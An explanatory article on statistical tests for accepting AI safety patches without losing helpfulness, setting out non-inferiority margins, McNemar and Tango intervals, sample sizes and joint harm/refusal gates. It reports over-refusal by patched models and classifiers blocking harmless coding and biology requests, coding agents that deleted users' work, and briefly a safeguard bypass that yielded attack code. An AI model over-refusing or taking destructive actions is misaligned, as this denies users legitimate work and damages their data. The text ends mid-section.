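# Statistical acceptance criteria for AI safety patches that must not reduce helpfulness

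## What a safety patch changes and what it means to accept one

A safety patch is a change to an AI system already in use, intended to reduce its harmful answers. It may change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its standing instructions, a filter around it, or the rules for which model handles which request. Developers often write a patch after somebody has found a way to get something dangerous out of the system. Whoever decides whether to release the patch needs to know whether it reduces harm and whether the system remains about as useful to everyone else. The second is harder to establish because it requires evidence that little has changed, and one common way of testing for that will pass almost any patch if the test is small enough.

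In a case from June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic trained a new filter in response. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company didn't say how much more often, so outsiders lacked a figure they needed to judge the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

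### Four kinds of patch

Over-refusal means refusing, blocking or downgrading a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which contains a violent word but is about stopping a computer program. All the common kinds of patch can cause over-refusal, but in different ways.

The most direct patch is further training, in which the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model on the pairs. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined what else a model learns from such pairs. For example, a training request might ask for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Only the fakery is harmful, but the model can also learn to refuse requests that contain harmless phrases from the same example, such as "create a video" and "can you help me". The researchers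 call these harmless cues refusal triggers. To test the idea, they had another model rewrite each training request to remove the harm, so that a question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. A small open model (a version of Llama 3 without its usual safety restrictions) refused about 4% of these rewritten requests before training on refusals alone, and all of them afterward.

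The usual remedy is to mix ordinary helpful examples into the training, but it worked badly here. After training with about 22,000 general-purpose examples added, the same model gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of the requests in three sets of harmful requests, down from 80% or more, but it also refused about 96% of the problems in a standard school mathematics test. A second small model refused 30% of those problems after the same training. When Xue and colleagues replaced the general examples with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers, the first model refused only 1% of the mathematics problems, but its rate of harmful answers rose to between 2% and 8%. A patch to a commercial model, which already has safety training, would probably cause smaller changes. The form of the refusals may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits them into a stock statement and an explanation,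 and compares training on either part alone with training on both.

A developer can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, without changing the model's weights. An instruction written to prevent one kind of abuse then applies to every request, and the model may apply it more broadly than its author intended. A similar problem affected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in July 2026. According to the blog post *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), new instructions led its automatic reviewer to flag ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, and OpenAI withdrew the instructions within four days.

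Some patches combine the two methods. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes coding models that were more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as deleting work, when they encountered a user's edits. OpenAI trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, rewarded it for leaving them in place, and added instructions to clarify any conflict before continuing. A patch like this risks over-refusal, in which the agent keeps stopping to ask when nothing is at stake.

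A classifier is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that screens requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. The developer chooses the score at which it blocks, and a lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for software developers, says that legitimate security work "may occasionally be flagged". If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may also suspend a user's access, or that of a whole organisation if it has not given its users separate identifiers. These suspensions prevent later requests, which a count of blocked requests leaves out.

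SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes more than 30 reports in April 2026 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, blocking seemingly harmless content. These complaints are good evidence that false alarms happen, but they cannot give a rate because they don't include the number of harmless requests that went through.

A developer can route a flagged request to a less capable model instead of blocking it, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes automatic fallbacks, and OpenAI offers some users a retry on a faster model that may be worse at complex requests. The user still gets an answer, so the loss in helpfulness is easy to overlook. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which a fallback does not produce.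 A count of over-refusals therefore has to include fallbacks explicitly.

### Two rates and two sets of requests

The harm rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, blocks or downgrades. Each rate is measured on a different kind of request, so a developer needs a separate test set for each. A system that refused everything would have a harm rate of zero, and testing it only on harmful requests would not show that it was useless.

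Pooling harmful and harmless test requests into a single score makes the result depend on an arbitrary mix of the two. Suppose a patch prevents harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests but makes the model refuse an extra 10% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the total number of errors stays the same. But in a million real requests, of which a thousand are harmful, the patch prevents 100 harmful answers and adds 99,900 unnecessary refusals. The patch might still be worth accepting if the harm is grave enough, but the pooled score doesn't show this tradeoff.

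Each rate also depends on how the developer chose the requests. OpenAI built the harm tests in its GPT-5.3-Codex card around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a set is useful for comparing two versions of a model but much less useful for estimating how often users receive harmful answers. Refusal rates on harmless requests also depend on the set. Before any patch, Xue and colleagues' Llama model refused none of the mathematics problems and 17% of the requests in a set compiled to provoke over-refusal.

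### Samples, intervals and two ways to be wrong

Developers cannot test every request that users might send, so they test a sample and infer the rest. Suppose the old version of a system refuses 20 of 500 harmless requests (4%) and the patched version refuses 25 (5%). A different 500 would have given somewhat different figures, so part or all of that one-point rise may be chance. A model's results can also vary between runs on the same requests. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an unchanged model ran twice with the same command on about 25,000 benchmark questions, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong.

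A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of values for the true difference. Across repeated samples, 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true difference. If the two versions in the example treated 25 of the 500 requests differently, the 95% interval for the change in over-refusal would run from about one percentage point lower to about three points higher.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the data count strongly against it. Kübler and colleagues wanted to catch damage from changes that make models cheaper to run, and their null hypothesis was that the old and new versions are equally accurate. They reject it only when a drop as large as the observed one would be rare if it were true, which by convention means less than 5% of the time. (They add that the figure of 5% has no deeper meaning.)

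A developer deciding whether to ship a patch can make two errors. False acceptance is shipping a patch that makes the system worse than the developer would tolerate, and false rejection is holding back a patch that was fine. The 5% limit applies to only one of these errors, depending on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is "no worse", the limit applies to false rejection, so the test will reject at most one in twenty of the patches that changed nothing. The risk of accepting a damaging patch then depends on the sample size and can be very large. If the null hypothesis is "worse by too much", the limit applies to false acceptance instead.

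### Three ways to decide

The simplest rule is to compare the two percentages. The developer decides that a rise from 4% to 5% is negligible and ships the patch. This comparison shows which version did better on those 500 requests, and by how much, but not how much the result might differ on the next 500.

Claims of this sort are common in research on compressing language models to save computing costs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None of the sources had stated in advance how large a difference would be too large. In one of Singh's own experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems. One version alone solved about 9% of the problems, and the other alone solved nearly as many. Which version scored higher depended on the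 random sample of text used to calibrate the compression. A safety patch could similarly leave the over-refusal rate unchanged while some users lose answers and others gain them.

A more careful developer tests whether the patch made the model significantly worse and ships if the test finds no such effect. A significant result is strong evidence of damage, and Kübler and colleagues could detect a drop as small as 0.3 percentage points with some 20,000 questions. If the result is not significant, however, the patch may have done no damage or the test may have been too small to detect it. The patch in the example would pass because its interval includes zero, even though the same data are compatible with a rise in over-refusal from 4% to 7%.

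Medical statisticians have long objected to reading "not significant" as "no difference". Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, cite a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding (bleeding from swollen veins). The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With that sample, they had a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the amount they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

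This rule also creates a bad incentive, because a developer can make a patch more likely to pass by testing fewer requests. A developer who tests a great many may detect a loss of helpfulness too small for any user to care about, and the rule then rejects the patch. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that a version that barely passes may still be slightly worse, and that one with a measurable loss may be worth having.

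The remaining option is to show that any worsening is smaller than a stated margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines a margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. For a safety patch, it is the largest worsening that the developer will tolerate, fixed before anyone sees the data. The null hypothesis becomes that the patch is worse by at least the margin, and the developer has to overturn it. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. (Singh uses an equivalence test, which sets a limit in both directions, but nobody would hold back a patch for refusing too few harmless requests.)

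With a margin of two points, the patch in the example fails because its interval reaches three. More test requests would narrow the interval and might let the patch pass, so a small test now puts the developer at a disadvantage. The number required can be large. Singh calculated that it would take 2,730 problems to show that the two compressed models were within two points of each other, and the experiment used 1,000. The margin rule can also be the more lenient of the two rules. If a very large test put the rise in over-refusal between 0.3 and 0.9 points, the patch would pass despite doing real damage.

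Failing to show that a patch is non-inferior is different from showing that it reduces helpfulness. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing companion chatbots with simulated users, classifies its comparisons as different, equivalent or undetermined, and warns that an interval containing zero does not establish equivalence. The 500-request example is undetermined. A developer checking only for a statistically significant loss of helpfulness would ship the patch, while one who had set a two-point margin would collect more data. The margin can't be derived from the statistics. Someone has to judge how much extra over-refusal the reduction in harm is worth, and a ten-point margin would let nearly any patch pass.

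### Loosening a filter

The same problem arises in reverse when a developer relaxes a safeguard that has been refusing too much. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, and in August 2026 it replaced this with a narrower one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. A change like this is meant to reduce over-refusal without raising the harm rate by more than a set margin. To test it, the developer needs a set of harmful requests, including attempts to trick the classifier, and the null hypothesis is that harm has risen by at least the margin. Wrongly accepting the change would let dangerous answers back in. Anthropic says misuse in biology could be catastrophic, which is a reason to set a far smaller margin than one would for refused homework questions.

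Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate. In June it published a figure for the harm blocked but none for the harmless requests caught, and in August it did the opposite. The 85% figure also doesn't measure over-refusal alone. It includes fallbacks of every kind, so any harmful requests that now get past the classifier would add to the apparent improvement. To rule that out, Anthropic would have to report how the old and new classifiers each performed on requests already known to be harmful.

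## Testing whether helpfulness has fallen by less than a set margin

Suppose a developer decides, before testing a patched model, to tolerate only a rise in refusals of less than one percentage point. The developer then runs the old and patched versions on the same 2,000 harmless prompts. The old version refuses 60 of them (3%) and the patched version refuses 72 (3.6%), a rise of 0.6 points. That is below the limit, but the developer still has to show that the true rise, across all the requests the prompts were drawn from, is also below one point.

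### The test and the interval

Let δ be the true rise in the over-refusal rate and m the margin. In symbols, the null hypothesis of the non-inferiority test and its alternative are:

H₀: δ ≥ m

H₁: δ < m

The developer doesn't know δ, only the observed rise, d, and its standard error, which is roughly how far d would typically land from δ in repeated samples. The test statistic is the distance from d up to the margin, counted in standard errors:

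z = (m − d) / standard error

If the true rise were exactly m, z would exceed 1.96 in about 2.5% of samples, and in fewer if the true rise were larger. A developer who rejects H₀ only when z exceeds 1.96 therefore has at most about a 2.5% chance of accepting a patch that is worse by the margin or more.

The condition z > 1.96 is the same as d + 1.96 × standard error < m, whose left-hand side is the upper end of the ordinary 95% confidence interval. So the developer can skip the test statistic, compute the interval and check whether all of it lies below the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the same correspondence for comparisons of two predictive models on one dataset. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses a single 95% interval for every kind of claim about a new drug. The drug is superior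 if the whole interval is on the good side of zero, and non-inferior if it is all on the good side of the margin.

An equivalence test adds a limit in the other direction. Its null hypothesis is that the difference, δ, is at least m in either direction. The usual method is TOST (two one-sided tests), which statisticians developed for comparing generic drugs with the originals. One test has to show that δ is below +m and the other that it is above −m. Using two tests does not raise the risk of a false pass above that of a single test, because δ can be beyond only one of the limits, and a false pass requires the test for that limit to be wrong. With each test at 5%, TOST amounts to checking that a 90% interval lies entirely between −m and +m, which is how Singh describes it for compressed models.

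TOST is suited to showing that two versions behave alike, for example when a developer wants to keep relying on test results from the old version.

### One side or two, and how strict

A one-sided test is appropriate when a result in the other direction would lead to the same decision as no change. A developer would ship a safety patch that reduced over-refusal just as readily as one that left it alone, so only a rise matters. The developer has to choose the direction of the test before seeing the data. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test for damage to a model and point out that it halves the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed) whenever the model did worse. Someone who chooses the direction after seeing the data always gets the halved p-value, which raises the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test to 10%.

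The strictness of the test is a separate choice. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side and a 90% interval leaves 5%. The European Medicines Agency expects the 95% interval even for non-inferiority. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains that this keeps different trial designs consistent and that the same interval can show that the new treatment is significantly worse. The CONSORT guidelines, a widely used standard for reporting trials, allow either level in some situations.

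Others think the stricter level is wasteful. *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin* describes their objection that a researcher who wants a 5% risk but uses a 95% interval gets half that risk and loses about 10% of the test's power. (Power is the probability that a test succeeds when it should.) The normal approximation gives a similar loss, from 80% power at a one-sided 5% level to about 70% at 2.5%. The developer would need about 27% more prompts to get back to 80%.

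In the example, the standard error is 0.35 points, for reasons explained next. The 95% interval for the rise runs from about −0.1 to 1.28 points, and the 90% interval from about 0.03 to 1.17. With a margin of 1.2 points, the patch would therefore pass at a one-sided 5% level but fail at 2.5%, so a developer who publishes the margin also needs to publish the level for readers to know the rule. There is a case for 5% when a mistake would lead to some refused coding questions and the developer could withdraw the patch the next day. That case is much weaker when the mistake would be missing a rise in harmful answers.

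### Prompts on which the versions differ

Both versions answered the same prompts, so their results come in pairs:

| | Patched version refuses | Patched version answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 42 | 18 |
| Old version answers | 30 | 1,910 |

Score each prompt +1 if the patched version newly refuses it, −1 if it newly answers it and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is (30 − 18) / 2,000, which is the rise of 0.6 points. If b is the number of new refusals, c the number of new answers and n the number of prompts, the standard error of that average is

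√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

which here is √47.9 / 2,000, or 0.35 points. The 42 prompts that both versions refused and the 1,910 that both answered don't appear in it separately. Move 1,000 prompts from the "both answer" cell to the "both refuse" cell, and the refusal rates jump to 53% and 53.6%, but the difference and its interval stay exactly where they were. All the information about whether refusals went up or down is in the 48 prompts on which the versions differ. Statisticians call these discordant pairs, and their share of the test set (2.4% here) is the discordance rate.

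Ignoring the pairing discards information and widens the interval. If the developer treated the two refusal rates as if they came from separate samples of 2,000 prompts, the standard error would be 0.56 points and the interval would run from −0.5 to 1.7. The patch would then fail even with a 1.5-point margin, which it passes with the paired interval.

When there is a margin, the prompts that didn't change matter because they still count in the denominator. Kübler and colleagues prove that removing them does no harm when the question is only whether a model got worse at all, and they recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to change. In one benchmark of 12,032 questions, 5,604 came out the same way in all ten of their trial runs. A developer with a margin in percentage points can't drop prompts so freely. Suppose the 500 most sensitive prompts contained all 48 changes. If the developer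 tested only those, the same 12 extra refusals would be a rise of 2.4 points, and a one-point margin would correspond to only five extra refusals.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 2,000 prompts were 200 requests in ten wordings each, and the patch always affected all ten wordings of a request in the same way, the correct interval would be about three times as wide. *Beyond Point Estimates* deals with this kind of clustered data.

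### What McNemar's test and the Tango interval are for

McNemar's test (1947) is the standard way to check whether two paired rates differ at all. If the patch made no difference overall, each of the 48 discordant prompts would be as likely to be a new refusal as a new answer, like the toss of a fair coin. The statistic is (b − c) / √(b + c), or 12 / √48 = 1.73, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.08.

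The p-value depends on the version of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions over 9,595 combinations of sample size and rates. The plain version's error rate exceeded the 5% limit in 29% of the combinations, but never went above 5.4%. The exact version, which uses the coin-toss probabilities directly, never exceeded the limit, but it was so cautious that its error rate averaged 2%. A continuity-corrected version, which approximates the exact one, was just as cautious. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both and recommend a mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It stayed within the limit in every combination and had nearly as much power as the plain version.

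On the example's 48 discordant prompts, the plain test gives a p-value of 0.083, the mid-p test 0.085, the exact test 0.111 and the corrected test 0.112. Software may choose the test without the user noticing. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the corrected test otherwise. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test, which gives 0.056, just above the usual 5% limit. The plain one-sided test gives 0.042 and would flag the patch. When the rule is to ship unless the test finds significant damage, an overcautious test therefore makes the patch more likely to ship.

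None of these versions includes a margin. For paired data, *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) supplied a test of whether a new treatment is worse by less than a set amount, and a confidence interval that always agrees with the test. With a margin of zero, Tango's test becomes McNemar's. A developer can use McNemar's test to look for a change in helpfulness and Tango's interval to decide whether the change is small enough.

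Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* that a test by the statistician Nam has become the standard for planning such studies, and that the Tango interval matches it. Their example, a stroke study, resembles a model comparison because each patient had ward rounds both by video and in person on the same day. The researchers wanted to know whether the video assessments were correct nearly as often as the in-person ones.

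For the 2,000 prompts, the Tango interval runs from −0.08 to 1.32 points, and the interval from the standard error above runs from −0.08 to 1.28, so the choice of method makes little difference here. It matters in small tests, especially when all the changes go one way. This happens when a new filter is put in front of an unchanged model, because the filter can add refusals but not remove any. Tango simulated this pattern with treatments that were worse than the old one by exactly a 10-point margin and never succeeded where it had failed. A test based on the ordinary standard error wrongly accepted 8.7% of them with 80 pairs and 18.7% with 30 pairs, when the limit was 5%. Tango's test accepted about 4% in both cases.

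The Tango interval requires both versions' outcomes for each prompt. If one version times out or the grader fails on its answer, the developer has only one outcome. Hengelbrock and colleagues describe a regression method that uses these incomplete pairs and gives narrower intervals, but only if the reasons outcomes are missing are unrelated to what those outcomes would have been. This condition may well fail for timeouts on long, difficult requests.

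### "Not significant" does not mean "no worse"

The patch in the example shows no significant drop in helpfulness (p = 0.08), but the confidence interval for the drop extends to 1.3 points, so the patch fails the non-inferiority test at a one-point margin. It would have passed on the same data if the developer had set the margin at 1.5 points beforehand.

Suppose the developer had instead run 8,000 prompts and every count had been four times as large, with 120 new refusals and 72 new answers. The refusal rate still rises by 0.6 points, but the p-value drops to about 0.0005 and the interval narrows to between 0.3 and 0.9 points. The damage is now highly significant, yet the patch meets the one-point margin. With more evidence of the same effect, a developer who looks for significant damage switches from accepting the patch to rejecting it, while one who uses the margin switches from withholding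 judgement to accepting it.

The mistake is to treat a p-value as a measure of how large the damage could be. A p-value of 0.08 means that a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur about 8% of the time if the patch had no overall effect. It is calculated assuming that δ is zero, but the developer wants to rule out values of one point or more. As Axelsson argues, a skeptic could blame a non-significant result on lack of precision however large the study was, which is why these designs need a margin.

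The result is therefore inconclusive at a one-point margin. Researchers commonly presented such results as support for non-inferiority, according to surveys of the medical literature that Axelsson cites. This seems to have been more common when the treatment was new and the study had no non-profit funding. A developer reporting on its own patch has a similar interest in the outcome.

Changing the margin after seeing the results is another way to make a failed test pass. For example, someone who has seen an upper limit of 1.3 points can find reasons to prefer a margin of 1.5. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the fact, because it is hard to show convincingly that the choice wasn't based on the data.

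### How many prompts a test needs

Before running the test, the developer can estimate how many prompts it needs:

n ≈ D × (z₁ + z₂)² / (m − δ)²

D is the discordance rate. z₁ depends on the error limit (1.96 for one-sided 2.5%, 1.645 for 5%), and z₂ depends on the power (0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90%). The formula follows from the standard error, which is close to √(D/n) when the rise is small. The gap between the true rise and the margin must be at least z₁ + z₂ standard errors. The z₁ term is needed to meet the test's threshold, and the z₂ term allows for samples where the measured rise is larger than the true rise.

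With D at 2.4%, a one-sided 2.5% significance level and 80% power, a test with a one-point margin requires 0.024 × 7.85 / 0.01², or about 1,900 prompts, if the true rise is zero. If the true rise is 0.6 points, the gap between it and the margin shrinks from 1 point to 0.4, and the test requires about 11,800 prompts.

| Margin | True rise of 0 | True rise of 0.3 points | True rise of 0.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
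| 1 point | 1,900 | 3,800 | 11,800 |
| 1.5 points | 840 | 1,300 | 2,300 |
| 2 points | 470 | 650 | 960 |

The column that assumes no rise is probably the wrong one for a safety patch. All the common kinds of patch can cause over-refusal, so the developer should plan for a small rise. The 2,000 prompts in the example were enough for a patch with no effect, but a patch with a true rise of 0.6 points would have only about a one-in-five chance of passing, even though the developer had decided to accept a rise of that size.

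The discordance rate also has to be estimated, and a pilot run of a few hundred prompts will give a rough figure. The number of prompts needed is proportional to this rate, so doubling the rate doubles the number. Rerunning the unchanged old version gives a rough lower limit on the rate, since some outcomes flip by chance. Singh's planning tables for compressed models use rates from past comparisons.

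For TOST, the formula needs a larger z₂ when the true difference is zero, because an unlucky sample can then fail the test at either margin. A z₂ of 0.84 gives only 60% power, and 80% power requires 1.28. Singh plans equivalence tests with 0.84, so the figure quoted earlier of 2,730 mathematics problems for a two-point margin should be nearer 3,800.

If a team can't afford the required test, widening the margin makes the test cheaper but also lets a larger loss of helpfulness pass. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* used a two-point margin fixed in advance, and notes that its paired intervals extend about one point to each side, which makes two points about the smallest margin it could show. It also advises a smaller margin where wrong actions have very serious consequences. The European Medicines Agency is stricter about drugs. It says that when no feasible trial could rule out a difference that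 matters, researchers should say so instead of adopting whatever margin they can meet.

### Margins when the baseline is low

All the margins so far are absolute, set in percentage points. If the baseline rate of unnecessary refusals is 3%, a one-point margin allows it to grow by up to a third. If the baseline is 0.5%, the same margin allows the rate to triple. A relative margin, such as an increase of at most 50%, would allow 1.5 points on the 3% baseline and 0.25 points on the 0.5% baseline.

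*Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* (Azzolina, Bressan and colleagues, 2026) examines a trial that compared two kinds of breathing support for infants with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. The investigators set a margin of 15 percentage points for the increase in infants needing a breathing tube. Since 29% needed one under the standard treatment, the new treatment could have passed with a rate approaching 44%, which nearly doubles the odds. If the baseline had been 10%, the same margin would have tripled them. The paper also translates the margin into a number needed to harm, 1 divided by the margin. Fifteen points means one additional infant on a breathing tube for about every seven treated. For over-refusal, a one-point margin means one more unnecessary refusal per 100 harmless requests, whatever the baseline.

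That last figure is a good argument for absolute margins on over-refusal, since the burden on users depends on the number of extra refusals, not the ratio. Relative margins make more sense for harm. If a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of harmful requests, an absolute margin of one percentage point would accept a patch that raised that rate almost elevenfold.

However, a margin set as a fraction of the baseline requires many more prompts when the baseline is low. If the baseline is 3%, a margin of half the baseline is 1.5 points, and the table above shows that the test needs 840 prompts if nothing has changed. If the baseline is 0.2%, the margin is 0.1 points, and the test needs about 12,600 prompts even if the discordance rate is lower in the same proportion.

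An absolute margin can also become more lenient by accident if the baseline is lower than the developer assumed when setting the margin. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that investigators had overestimated the outcome rate under standard care for 31 of the 55 endpoints where they stated a forecast. On a fixed test set, the developer can mostly avoid this by measuring the old version's refusal rate before setting the margin, which can be done without learning how the patched version will perform. With live requests, the baseline may drift after it is measured.

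Medical statisticians have proposed a "non-inferiority frontier" for such cases, a rule fixed in advance that gives the margin for every possible baseline. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* presents this as a way for clinical judgement to decide whether and how the margin should depend on the baseline. *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier* reports simulations in which a fixed margin had the most power when the baseline matched the forecast. But when the baseline was lower than forecast, a fixed margin could pass a treatment even though its interval included a very large relative increase in risk.

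### When nothing goes wrong in the test

Harm tests often produce no harmful answers, but the true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. No harmful answers in 500 prompts is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. For a one-sided 97.5% interval, the limit is about 3.7/n, or 0.74% for 500 prompts.

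A developer who wants to show that a filter blocks an attack more than 99% of the time needs about 300 attempts, all of them blocked. The attempts have to differ in the way real ones would, because 300 copies of one prompt with the names changed are closer to one attempt than to 300.

Similarly, when no prompt changes its outcome in a paired test, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from zero to zero, whether there are 20 prompts or 20,000. Tango's interval avoids this. In this case it extends z² / (n + z²) to each side of zero, where n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 500 prompts, that is about 0.76 points. Even if the two versions agree on every prompt, a developer therefore needs at least 381 prompts to meet a one-point margin at the one-sided 2.5% level, and about 3,840 to meet a margin of 0.1 points.

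### The probability that the patch is good enough

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that this particular patch has lowered helpfulness by less than the margin m. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing which values of δ are plausible before the test, and combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. The share of the posterior below m is the probability that the patch meets the margin. A confidence interval does not give this probability, though many people read it as if it did.

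With a prior that treats all values of δ as equally plausible, the posterior for the 2,000 prompts is close to a normal curve centred on 0.6 points with a standard deviation of 0.35. The probability that the true rise in over-refusal is below one point is about 88%, and the probability that it is below 1.5 points is over 99%. The probability that the patch increased over-refusal at all is about 96%, even though the same data showed "no significant worsening".

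Azzolina and colleagues reanalysed the infant breathing trial in this way. They found a 99% probability that the new treatment met the margin of 15 points and a 90% probability that it was actually better. They argue that clinicians find such statements easier to use than a p-value, and that one analysis can report the result on absolute and relative scales together. (Another Bayesian approach uses Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The software package *baymedr* calculates them for superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority designs.)

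The decision may not change. With that flat prior, requiring a posterior probability of 97.5% is practically the same as requiring the 95% interval to lie below the margin, and the patch still fails with a one-point margin. A developer could decide that 88% is enough, but that amounts to running the earlier test with a 12% risk of false acceptance.

An informative prior changes the result more. Suppose the developer's earlier patches hardly affected over-refusal, so the developer starts from a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Combining this prior with the same 2,000 prompts lowers the best estimate of the rise from 0.6 points to about 0.26, and raises the probability that the rise is below one point to more than 99.9%. This is a sensible use of evidence if the earlier patches were similar to the new one. But if the new patch works differently, for example because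 it adds a filter while the earlier ones were further training, then a patch that would not pass on the data alone has passed because of the prior. The developer should therefore fix and publish both the prior and the margin before the test, and also report the result under a flat prior.

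## Requiring less harm and preserved helpfulness at once

The developer hasn't yet shown that the patch in the running example keeps over-refusal within one point of the old version's. The patch also has to reduce harm, which the developer tests on a separate set of 500 harmful prompts. The old version gives unsafe answers to 60 of them (12%) and the patched version to 35 (7%).

| | Patched version unsafe | Patched version safe |
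|---|---|---|
| Old version unsafe | 25 | 35 |
| Old version safe | 10 | 430 |

The patch fixes 35 unsafe answers and introduces 10 new ones. The paired standard error is 1.3 points, so the 5-point drop in unsafe answers has a 95% interval from about 2.4 to 7.6. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0002. *SafeStart* (2026), which examines a way of running large models more cheaply, analyses safety the same way. It counts how many of 472 harmful requests flip from a safe answer to a harmful one or back, and reports McNemar tests and Tango intervals.

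To accept the patch, the developer needs both results. Let h be the true change in the harm rate (negative if the patch helps), with δ and m as before:

H₀: h ≥ 0 or δ ≥ m

H₁: h < 0 and δ < m

The null hypothesis is that the patch fails to reduce harm, raises over-refusal by at least the allowed margin, or both. The developer runs a superiority test on harm and a non-inferiority test on over-refusal, and accepts the patch only if it passes both. The example patch passes on harm but not on over-refusal, so the developer rejects it.

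Some developers already use this kind of gate, but without statistical tests. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Intel that rewrites the safety instructions around a model and tests each revision. It kept a revision only if unsafe answers did not increase, refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most two points, and at least one of the two rates improved. The gate compared observed rates, and the unsafe rate came from about 90 prompts. One revision failed at first because a platform error had removed a prompt, so its one unsafe answer in 89 counted as an increase over one in 90. The gate rejected another revision over a single answer, but in a fresh test on two models, that revision had the lowest unsafe rate of any version on one of them. Khan and colleagues say that a gate based on significance would have needed much larger test sets than were practical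 for them.

### Why two tests need no correction

Researchers who run several tests usually make each one stricter. The FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) shows why: with ten independent outcomes, each tested at a one-sided 2.5% level, a useless drug has about a 22% chance of succeeding on at least one. That matters if any one success is enough, but a patch that has to pass every test gets no extra chances from additional tests.

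Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, worked it out for manufactured goods such as upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for things like strength, colourfastness and flammability. He proposed testing each standard at the usual level and accepting the fabric only if it passed every test. This keeps the probability of accepting an unacceptable fabric at or below α, the error limit of each test. Such a fabric violates at least one standard, and it passes the test for that standard with probability at most α. Requiring it to pass the other tests as well cannot increase its chance of acceptance, whether or not the tests are independent.

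Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, object that the rule can be far stricter than it looks. A patch that does nothing about harm and raises over-refusal by exactly the margin has a 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600, chance of passing both tests. To limit the risk of wrongly accepting such a patch to 2.5%, each test could use a significance level of about 15.8%. The example patch would then pass, because its p-value on the helpfulness test is 0.12.

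The FDA considers it unacceptable to relax the limit even from 5% to 6% or 7%, because each outcome needs convincing evidence of its own. Relaxing it is also risky because, in Berger's analysis, false acceptance is most likely when a product narrowly misses one standard and easily meets the others. A patch that removes most harmful answers and raises over-refusal by exactly one point will almost always pass the harm test, so at the relaxed level it has nearly a 15.8% chance of acceptance. This situation is common with safety patches, since a model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more harmful requests.

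### The cost in power

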